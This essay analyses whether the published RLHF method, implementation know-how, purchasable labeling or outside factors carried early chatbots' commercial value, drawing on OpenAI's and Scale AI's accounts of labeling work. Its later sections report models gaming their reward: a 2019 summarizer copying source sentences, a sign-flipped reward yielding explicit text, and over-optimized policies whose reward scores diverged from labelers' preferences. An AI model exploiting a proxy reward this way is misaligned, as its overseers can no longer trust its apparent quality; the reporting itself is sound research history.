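# Whether Ideas or Implementation Know-How Carried the Commercial Value of Human-Feedback Training

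## How human-feedback training works and what counts as idea or know-how

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or human-feedback training, tunes a language model towards answers that people prefer. People compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model on those comparisons to score new answers. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The method began as safety research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down as a formula. Five years later, OpenAI used a descendant of the method to make ChatGPT.

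OpenAI published papers on the steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rivals could read. But a chatbot business also needs people to compare the model's answers, staff who can keep the training from going wrong, a strong language model to start from, and a product that customers want to use. Any of these might have accounted for the commercial value of RLHF, and telling them apart requires knowing something about what happens at each step.

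### The pipeline

Human-feedback training starts with a base model, a neural network that developers have trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Such a model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a request. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI gave the example of asking GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would come next if the request were text on a random web page.

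Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first remedy. Labelers, who are paid to write or judge answers, write good responses to a set of prompts, and developers train the base model to imitate those responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that labelers wrote the earliest prompts because users of plain GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. Customers trying out an early InstructGPT on OpenAI's web interface later supplied most of the rest.

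Labelers then judge answers instead of writing them. For InstructGPT, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people gave inconsistent marks in early experiments, which is one reason to collect rankings instead of marks out of ten. A ranking of $K$ answers gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36.

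These pairs train the reward model. Developers take a copy of the SFT model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. They then adjust the copy to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $D$ is the set of human comparisons. The reward model's score for an answer is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ is all the model's adjustable numbers. $E$ is an average over the data. The fraction in front keeps prompts with many ranked answers from counting more than prompts with few. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

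Suppose a labeler prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model currently scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the scores imply a 73% chance that the labeler picks A. The loss for this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the difference would be −1, the implied chance 27% and the loss about 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Training therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, and adjusts the scores most when the reward model has the pair in the wrong order. This method assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines the odds of one beating the other. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players.

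In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pursuing the score alone would be a mistake. The reward model has seen only certain kinds of text, and outside that range its scores mean little, so the language model could drift towards strange output that happens to score well. InstructGPT's training objective includes a penalty against this:

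$$E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\Big[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\big]$$

The model in training is $\pi_\phi^{RL}$, with adjustable numbers $\phi$, and $\pi^{SFT}$ is the frozen SFT model. The first average runs over prompts and the answers that the model in training gives to them. Each $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the SFT model. If an answer scores 1.5 but has become about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, the logarithm is 2. With $\beta=0.1$, the score after the penalty is 1.3, while with $\beta=1$ it is −0.5 because the penalty exceeds the original score. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,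 a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The final term, with weight $\gamma$, mixes in some of the original training text ($D_{\text{pretrain}}$), because Ouyang and colleagues saw performance on some standard language tests fall without it.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train without a separate reward model. The model that best satisfies the penalized objective (leaving out the $\gamma$ term) has a known formula, which can be rearranged to give an answer's reward as $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can replace $r_\theta$ in the pairwise loss with the $\beta\log$ term and train the language model directly on the preference data, a method called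 DPO.

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues list several earlier studies of learning from comparisons and claim as their own contribution extending the method to deep neural networks and much harder tasks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and picked the better clip. They judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

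Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI moved the method to language in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make its prose more cheerful or more descriptive. Summarizing went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers liked the result, perhaps because some of them treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The labels came from Scale AI, a data vendor, whose software interface took in a text with four candidate answers and returned a choice. On one summarization task, the vendor's labelers made the same choice as the researchers 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 25% agreement.

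In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models and managed the labelers much more closely, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback on their performance. Labelers now agreed with researchers on 77% of two-way choices (where guessing gives 50%), about as often as the researchers agreed among themselves. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples. Because Stiennon and colleagues also changed the size of the models, the timing of data collection and parts of the algorithm, comparing their results with the 2019 paper's cannot show how much of the progress came from managing labelers better or from any other single change.

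On 27 January 2022 OpenAI announced that InstructGPT was now the default on its API, the service through which outside developers use its models. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model over a hundred times larger. Earlier versions had been in beta on the API for more than a year. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. ChatGPT followed in November. OpenAI (2022) reported using the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The base model was a newer one from the GPT-3.5 series, and the public could use the result for free in a chat window.

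*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one of several training tools by 2024. Developers now also apply reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and AI systems supply much of the feedback that people once gave. Evidence from 2022 is therefore more relevant to how the first chatbots became commercially valuable than to what a developer would pay for in 2026.

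### Four candidate carriers of value

The first candidate is the published method, meaning what a competent outsider can learn from papers, released code and released data. By the end of 2022 this included the order of the steps, both formulas, Ziegler and colleagues' working code for a small GPT-2 model, and 64,832 summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues.

Implementation know-how is the skill and organizational routine that makes the published method work. It includes managing labelers, running the data pipeline, tuning the reward model and keeping reinforcement learning stable. Much of it looks trivial once pointed out. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, who rebuilt the 2020 summarization system, warn in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) against the common shortcut of using the same symbol to mark the end of a text and to fill the empty space after it. Training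 ignores that symbol as filler, so the model never learns to stop and a summary may run on indefinitely. Neither formula shows this problem. The reward model is a larger worry because, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a reliable one is hard to train and a poor one can greatly affect everything that follows.

The line between idea and know-how shifts over time. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted (it fitted the particular comparisons in its training data too closely) when they shuffled all the pairs together, and they fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt as a unit. They also found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, and used one with 6 billion. Both lessons were know-how inside OpenAI until the paper appeared, and have been part of the published method since, though copying a fix doesn't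 teach a reader to diagnose the next fault. A new idea can also make old know-how unnecessary. DPO has no separate reward model to tune and no reinforcement-learning loop to stabilize, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says it makes implementation significantly less complex. Lambert roughly estimates that DPO reaches 80% or more of the final performance.

Purchasable inputs are labor, datasets and vendor services. They are easy to confuse with know-how because a vendor may sell both at once. The 2019 agreement figures suggest how different the two can be. OpenAI could buy tens of thousands of judgments through an interface, but buying them did not ensure that they were the judgments the researchers had in mind.

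The remaining candidate is a set of factors outside RLHF, namely the base model, the chat interface, free access and distribution. OpenAI suggested that its procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since the tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data that went into the base model. Lambert similarly writes that base models "determine the ceiling" and that later training has served to reach it. Distribution also matters within RLHF, because customers wrote about four fifths of the prompts OpenAI used to train the InstructGPT reward model and all of those in the reinforcement-learning step. A firm without customers could have hired the same labelers but would not have had those prompts.

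Most steps fall under several headings.

| Step | Published method | Implementation know-how | Purchasable inputs | Outside RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | | | The model itself |
| Demonstrations and SFT | Training by imitation | Choosing prompts, instructing labelers | Labelers' time, ready-made examples | Customers' prompts |
| Ranked answers | Comparing several answers to one prompt | Screening labelers, checking agreement | Labelers' time, vendor services | Customers' prompts |
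| Reward model | Pairwise loss | Choosing its size, preventing overfitting | Preference datasets | Quality of the base model it grows from |
| Reinforcement learning | Penalized objective, PPO | Setting $\beta$ and $\gamma$, keeping training stable | | Customers' prompts, quality of the base model |
| Release as a chatbot | | | | Chat interface, free access, distribution |

"Commercial value" is also ambiguous. It could mean the total revenue an input makes possible, estimated by asking how much the industry would earn without it. Or it could mean the advantage an input gives one firm over its rivals, which depends on whether the rivals lack it. The two can differ sharply. If no chatbot would sell without RLHF, the published method makes a great deal of revenue possible, but it gives no firm a lead over competitors who have read the same papers and can apply them equally well. A modest trick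 for stabilizing training might add little to the industry's revenue and still keep its owner months ahead of rivals until they work it out.

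## How value can be divided among inputs that need each other

A training method and the know-how to run it are each of little use without the other, so it is unclear how much of the result to credit to each. Researchers worked on parts of this problem long before chatbots existed. Sociologists studied how much of a technique people can learn from documents. Economists asked who earns money from a technique that rivals can copy, and what rivals need to copy it.

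### What written instructions leave out

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, which includes a chapter on nuclear weapons written with Graham Spinardi, distinguishes tacit from explicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully put into words, and perhaps nobody can. For example, most people who ride a bicycle could not write down how they do it, so they teach their children by showing them and letting them practice.

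Some of this knowledge could be written down but hasn't been yet, as was the case with OpenAI's fix for its overfitting reward model until the InstructGPT paper described it. Knowledge that nobody can write down has to pass from person to person.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed the technique for building a TEA laser from laboratory to laboratory. The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory announced it in early 1970. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built one before could assemble the simpler version in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them.

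Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the sources included unpublished internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded after the Canadians had all visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve transfers of information he mapped involved people moving for a long stay. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser himself.

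Even the successful laboratories did not know which details mattered. One gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes how a builder could also overlook a detail that did matter. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

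The scientists could have written down some of the missing information but kept it secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article gives "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and other scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything more. Collins also thought his case unusually favorable to his argument, because the field was new and few of the scientists had learned the relevant skills as students. By the time he wrote, one article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to build from it first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were right.

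If human-feedback training resembles the TEA laser, most teams with only the papers will fail, and those that succeed will usually have had contact with people who have done it before. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can release the same code that it ran, whereas nobody could copy a working laser as easily. Code settles many details that an article leaves out, so released code should help a new team more than any laser paper did. It helps less with instructing labelers, or with deciding what to try next when the reward model's scores rise and the answers get worse.

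*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) extended the argument to the atomic bomb, a far larger undertaking. The idea of the bomb was essentially in place when the physicist Robert Serber lectured to the first recruits at Los Alamos in April 1943. A year earlier, the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, had written that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, but less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000.

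That growth shows how far the idea was from a working bomb, but not that the missing knowledge was tacit, since much of the work produced measurements and designs that others could read. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories are better evidence of tacit knowledge. Designers used programs of 100,000 to a million lines, yet thought a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured explosive yield. They relied on experienced colleagues to judge which parts of a program to trust. A newcomer took about five years to become useful, and one designer had tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook and failed. The designers were describing their own importance, so it is sensible to discount their accounts somewhat. Still, their situation has much in common with tuning a language model, where a costly training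 run also yields an overall result without showing which choice produced it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against overstating tacit knowledge as a barrier. Later programs can learn from earlier ones how hard the task is, skills can come from neighboring fields such as civilian nuclear power, and there may be simpler routes to a crude weapon. The same points apply to chatbots. ChatGPT showed rivals that human-feedback training could work in a popular product, many engineers already knew how to train large networks, and DPO later removed the need for reinforcement learning. Tacit knowledge should therefore delay imitators more often than it stops them. By the time of the study, five states besides the United States had carried out nuclear explosions, although even the Soviet and British programs, which began by trying to copy an American design, had to reinvent much of it.

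### Who profits when copying is easy

Teece (1986), in *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, argues that when rivals can copy an innovation quickly, the profit will often go to whoever controls the other things needed to sell it, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support. He calls these complementary assets.

Teece's later revision, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, opens with the CAT scanner, which the British firm EMI developed and introduced in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost its lead to later entrants, and by the eighth year it had left the business. Cases like this show that an inventor can lose to imitators, but not how often that happens.

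An inventor is more exposed to imitation when others can easily obtain the knowledge. Teece calls protection "tight" when a technology is relatively easy to protect, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and "loose" when it is almost impossible to protect, as with the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for solving a class of optimization problems. A training method described in a public paper is similarly hard to protect. Know-how is easier to protect because, as Teece notes, tacit knowledge is hard to transfer unless those who have it can demonstrate it.

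The kind of complementary asset also matters. Generic assets, such as most of the equipment for making running shoes, need no tailoring to the innovation, and a firm can usually get them on the open market. Dependence between the asset and the innovation runs one way for specialized assets and both ways for cospecialized ones. Mazda's rotary engine, for example, needed specialized repair shops, and those shops needed the engine. Labelers whom any developer can hire are close to generic. A popular chatbot and the process of tuning it are closer to cospecialized, since tuning makes the chatbot worth using and its users supply prompts for further tuning.

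The division of value also depends on timing. In Teece's account, firms first compete over what the product should be, and complementary assets matter little. Once the market settles on a dominant design, firms compete on price, and access to specialized assets becomes critical. If chatbots followed this pattern, skill at turning a base model into a good assistant would have given the largest lead early on, and the advantage would later have moved towards firms with customers, distribution and other assets that rivals could not easily obtain.

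However, copying is seldom equally easy for everyone. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a firm's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cite, among other evidence, a comparison in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than those who didn't. Firms gain this absorptive capacity partly through their own research, which therefore both produces new knowledge and helps them understand other people's.

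A firm cannot always buy the capacity when it needs it. Cohen and Levinthal cite findings that new technical staff take considerable time to become integrated, and argue that much of what staff need to know is specific to the firm, including its routines and who knows what. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may also fail to notice that an advance is important, and if it does notice, it has more to catch up on. They call the extreme case of falling behind in this way "lockout".

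For human-feedback training, this suggests that the same paper will help some readers much more than others, especially teams that already train and evaluate language models. Collins found that knowledge of how to build the TEA laser traveled with people, but if Cohen and Levinthal are right, hiring one person from OpenAI would do less for a firm with no relevant team than for a laboratory that nearly had the method working. The size of this difference depends on how hard the material is to learn. Where outsiders can use new knowledge without special expertise, prior research gives a firm no advantage in absorbing it.

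### A worked example

Suppose a firm already has a base model and a chat product, and its earnings from tuning the model depend on two other inputs, the method of human-feedback training and the know-how to run it. The numbers here are invented and could be in millions of dollars a year. With neither input, the firm earns 0. With the method alone, it earns 10, because its staff read the papers but run the training badly. With know-how alone, it earns 20, because skilled staff can get something out of simpler techniques. With both, it earns 100.

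Removing the method from the complete system reduces earnings from 100 to 20, a loss of 80. Removing the know-how reduces them to 10, a loss of 90. The method alone earns 10 and the know-how alone earns 20, so the remaining 70 is earned only when they are used together. Both losses include that 70, so they add up to 170 and can't be treated as each input's share of the value.

The same problem affects experiments that remove one component and measure the damage. They can show how much a working system needs that component, but the results are not shares of a total.

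The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is one way to get shares that add up to the total. It gives each input the value it adds when the inputs are combined one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Method adds | Know-how adds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Method, then know-how | 10 | 90 |
| Know-how, then method | 80 | 20 |
| Average | 45 | 55 |

Writing $v$ for the earnings from a set of inputs, $M$ for the method and $K$ for know-how, the method's share is

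$$\phi_M=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(M)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(M,K)-v(K)\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}(10)+\tfrac{1}{2}(80)=45.$$

With two inputs, this gives each input what it earns alone plus half of the joint 70. The equal split is a rule about fairness and doesn't describe what anyone would be paid, since an engineer with rare skills could bargain for more than half, and nobody has to pay for a method that is free to read.

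The shares also depend on which inputs are counted. The example took the base model for granted. Suppose it is instead a third input, which earns nothing alone and without which the other two earn nothing. Averaging over the six possible orders of arrival then gives about 38 to the base model, 33 to know-how and 28 to the method. The method's share has fallen from 45 to 28, although the firm, its product and its earnings are unchanged. A claim that human-feedback training produced some percentage of a chatbot's value therefore means little without a list of the inputs counted.

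### What changes when the method is public

Now suppose the method begins as one firm's secret. That firm has both the method and the know-how, and earns 100. One rival has the know-how but not the method and earns 20, and another has neither and earns 0. The firm then publishes the method.

Publication raises the skilled rival from 20 to 100 and the unskilled rival from 0 to 10. The first firm's lead over the skilled rival falls from 80 to 0, but its lead over the unskilled one falls only from 100 to 90. The gap between the two rivals, which is the value of know-how when both have the same access to the method, grows from 20 to 90. Publishing a method can therefore make the skill of using it more valuable, as the theory of absorptive capacity would suggest.

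The two meanings of commercial value now lead to very different results. The three firms together earn 210 and would earn 40 if the method disappeared everywhere, so 170 of their earnings depend on it. But the method gives none of them an advantage over the others, because all three have it.

The arithmetic leaves out competition over customers. Two firms selling equally good chatbots might cut prices until neither earned 100, leaving much of the value to users. The arithmetic also holds the value of know-how fixed. If a simpler algorithm or a good vendor let an unskilled team earn 70 from the published method instead of 10, know-how would add 30 instead of 90. Once know-how has spread as well, only Teece's complementary assets remain scarce, and their owners are likely to get the profits.

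### Evidence that would favor each candidate

There is a strong case for crediting the total value to the published method if products do much worse without human-feedback training, and if outsiders with the papers, released code and ordinary engineering skill soon match the originators. But such fast copying would also be evidence that the method is not a source of advantage, so a firm's long lead after publishing would have to come from something else.

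Evidence for know-how would look more like the case of the TEA laser. Teams with similar base models, data and computing power would get very different results from the same papers, and success would depend on having people who had done the work before. High pay for those people would fit this explanation, although employers might be paying for general talent. Secrecy is also ambiguous, because a firm may be guarding a recipe that a competitor could use within a day of reading it. Such a recipe would be an unpublished method that involves little tacit knowledge.

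If purchasable inputs carried the value, firms that spent more on labelers or bought better datasets would pull ahead, and firms that bought the same inputs would end up with similar models. But a developer gains no lead from a dataset that every rival can buy, and if only one vendor can provide a dataset, that vendor may be able to charge most of what it is worth.

Factors outside RLHF would better explain commercial success if the same tuning recipe led to a successful product on one base model and a poor one on another, or if a firm with many existing customers outsold a rival with a better-tuned model. The rest of the system has to be similar in each comparison, because a company with a strong base model may also have the most experienced staff and the most users, and its success alone is not enough to tell which of these mattered.

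## What OpenAI and Scale AI disclosed about building the first systems

Between 2019 and 2022 OpenAI described three projects that trained language models with human feedback: the 2019 experiments with GPT-2, the 2020 summarizer and InstructGPT. All three followed the same basic steps, yet the summarizer from the 2019 experiments mostly copied its source text, while InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's API. The papers therefore give some indication of how much work was needed beyond the basic idea, although larger base models explain part of the difference in results.

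Developers have an interest in making their own work look good, but these accounts are more useful than most because they also report failures, some of them embarrassing.

### Labelers who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons for their 2019 summarizer while it was training. To keep the reward model up to date, they kept sending new summaries to Scale AI's labelers and retrained the model 19 times as the answers came back.

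Labelers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. But the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers slightly preferred the summaries from an even cruder method, which returned the first three sentences of the text.

Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 11 from a version that had first learned to imitate human summaries and paraphrased more. The instructions told labelers to penalize invented information and didn't mention copying, but that doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. In its blog post on the project, OpenAI attributed that preference to labelers taking a shortcut to work faster.

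Collecting data during training made careless labeling hard to catch. By the time anyone identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's answers, and Ziegler and colleagues often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had ended. A bug in any part of the system also broke the whole run. The researchers concluded that data quality was probably what limited their results, and planned to collect data in batches.

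A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the answers with the lowest scores. This would normally produce gibberish, but the same error also kept the text fluent. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

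The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how well labelers understood the task. In the main text, labelers agreed with researchers 46% of the time on Reddit summaries, but a table in the appendix puts that rate at 38% and gives 46% as the rate at which labelers agreed with each other.

### The vendor's side of the project

Scale AI normally sent each task to several people and held back finished batches until it knew more about the labelers' accuracy. It could do neither for OpenAI, which needed about 5,000 answers an hour, each within 30 minutes. At that rate 60,000 judgments take only 12 hours, so quantity was not the difficulty. Many of the tasks had no clearly right answer, which made it hard to tell an honest labeler from one who was guessing.

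Scale AI relied on hidden test tasks. Its staff usually wrote these by hand, but for OpenAI it built a system to find them automatically. Several trusted labelers did the same small set of tasks, and any task on which nearly all chose the same answer became a test. The system then mixed the tests with ordinary tasks for the wider workforce and screened out people who did badly. It gave more tests to anyone whose accuracy seemed to be slipping.

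Labelers soon found a way around this. One project asked them to choose the most descriptive of four continuations of a text, and the correct answer was usually the longest. Labelers who always chose the longest were accurate enough to pass, and Scale AI observed that doing so would "prove far more lucrative than acting honestly". An audit showed that quality had dipped, and labelers were also spending less time on each task. Scale AI responded by adding tests in which the longest answer was wrong and giving them extra weight.

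Scale AI was describing its own product, in a post that also invited customers and job applicants to get in touch. The post includes no measurement of how much the hidden tests improved OpenAI's data. Scale AI's account of staff quickly catching and fixing problems also fits poorly with Ziegler and colleagues' complaint that they often learned of a problem too late. Both accounts could be right, since Scale AI caught the length shortcut in one task while the copying shortcut survived in another. The tests measured agreement with trusted labelers, so they would have rewarded copying if those labelers also favored copied summaries. But Scale AI had workers relabel a small sample from OpenAI's researchers every day, which should have given some protection.

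Scale AI later used the automatic system for all its language projects, so later customers could buy this know-how instead of having to solve OpenAI's problem themselves.

### Closer contact with labelers

For the 2020 summarizer, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI took over much of the quality control. They first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few labelers, discussed disagreements with them, and drafted instructions for a larger group. They recruited that group through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling services, Scale AI and Lionbridge. New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

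OpenAI paid its 2020 labelers by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. Scale AI's remark about a lucrative shortcut suggests that some of the 2019 labelers could earn more by working faster. An hourly wage weakens that incentive, although the 2020 labelers still had to meet a minimum speed.

The researchers built their own labeling website. Before labelers could see the original post, they had to write what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. Labelers then compared the summaries and marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. The researchers drew between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool so they could see where labelers disagreed. They also held office hours and occasional video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

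The instructions ranked the qualities of a good summary, starting with whether it captured the essence of the post. They gave no fixed rule for trading one quality against another, and told labelers, "This is something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website." This part of the task was tacit knowledge that labelers had to learn by being corrected.

Discussion seems to have helped the researchers agree too. They agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. The labelers' 77% agreement with researchers came from one fairly well-studied part of the data. Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73% agreement over the whole training set.

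However, removing data from labelers who agreed less often with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and removing judgments that labelers were unsure about made it worse. Perhaps the training and dismissals had already dealt with the worst labelers, or perhaps a large amount of slightly noisy data is better than a smaller amount of clean data.

### What else changed between 2019 and 2020

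Several other changes could have improved the summaries even if the labelers had worked exactly as before.

| | 2019 summarizer | 2020 summarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Base model in the main runs | Model already trained to imitate human summaries |
| Collection of comparisons | Continuous, during training | Large batches between training runs |
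| Answers in each comparison | Four | Two |
| Training texts | Reddit posts and news articles | Filtered Reddit posts |
| Main responsibility for quality control | Scale AI | OpenAI's researchers |

The choice of starting model alone greatly affected copying. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries. That version copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts, compared with 71% for the main version, even though the labelers came from the same service and had the same instructions. Its summaries were often inaccurate, but the result means that less copying in a later system is weak evidence of better labeling.

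Larger models also helped. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the amount of comparison data raised it by about 1.1. Going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters is slightly more than three doublings, which at that rate would raise accuracy by five or six points. This estimate is rough because the 2019 and 2020 base models were also trained differently.

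The 2020 team also changed the reinforcement learning. PPO uses a value function to estimate how much reward the model can expect. The team gave the value function its own network, because sharing parameters with the language model could partly destroy what the language model had learned in its original training. They also trained each reward model from three to ten random starting points and kept the best, because the starting values and the order of the data affected the outcome.

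OpenAI's researchers had to judge how far to push the training. Using an earlier reward model, they trained summarizers with different penalties for moving away from the starting model. A little optimization improved the summaries, but with more, labelers liked the results less even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" gives the final penalty setting, 0.05, but another team with different data would have to run its own tests to find where its reward model stops being reliable.

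Building these models was expensive. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one training processor running for a day). Labelers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and researchers spent significant time checking the quality of the comparisons. OpenAI considered it too expensive to put the same amount of labor into writing good example summaries for a model to imitate. The human-feedback models' advantage over the imitation models therefore partly reflects a large labeling effort that the imitation models never received. Summary length also accounts for about a third of the advantage at 6.7 billion parameters.

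Some of the effort was exploration that a later team could skip. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for choosing which summaries to send to labelers, and they thought a simpler procedure could probably reproduce their results. A later group rebuilt the system with some difficulty.

### InstructGPT's labelers

InstructGPT had to handle almost any request, so labelers could no longer learn just one task. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They screened candidates partly on how well they agreed with researchers about which text was sensitive and how to rank answers, and on how they responded to sensitive prompts. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room, as they had in 2020. They kept the group small to make it easier to communicate with the contractors, who worked full-time.

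The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. So labelers could agree without screening, though it may have served its other purpose of finding people who would notice harmful answers. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the contractors did, so the model had learned more than its trainers' own preferences.

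The researchers tested this another way by dividing the contractors into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of contractors in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. This small difference suggests that a rival would not have needed these particular 40 people. The test doesn't show how much a rival would have needed the researchers' instructions, because all five groups worked under them.

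### Prompts, engineering and cost

The three stages of training used different sets of prompts.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Written by customers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

The first column overstates the variety of the supervised data, because the researchers made several training examples from the same labeler-written instruction by combining it with different sample answers. Each reward model prompt came with a ranking of several answers, so the number of prompts understates the amount of data.

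The customers had typed their prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI notified them that it might use the prompts for training. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates and took no more than about 200 prompts from any one organization, so that a few heavy users would not dominate the dataset. They also removed personal information from the training prompts.

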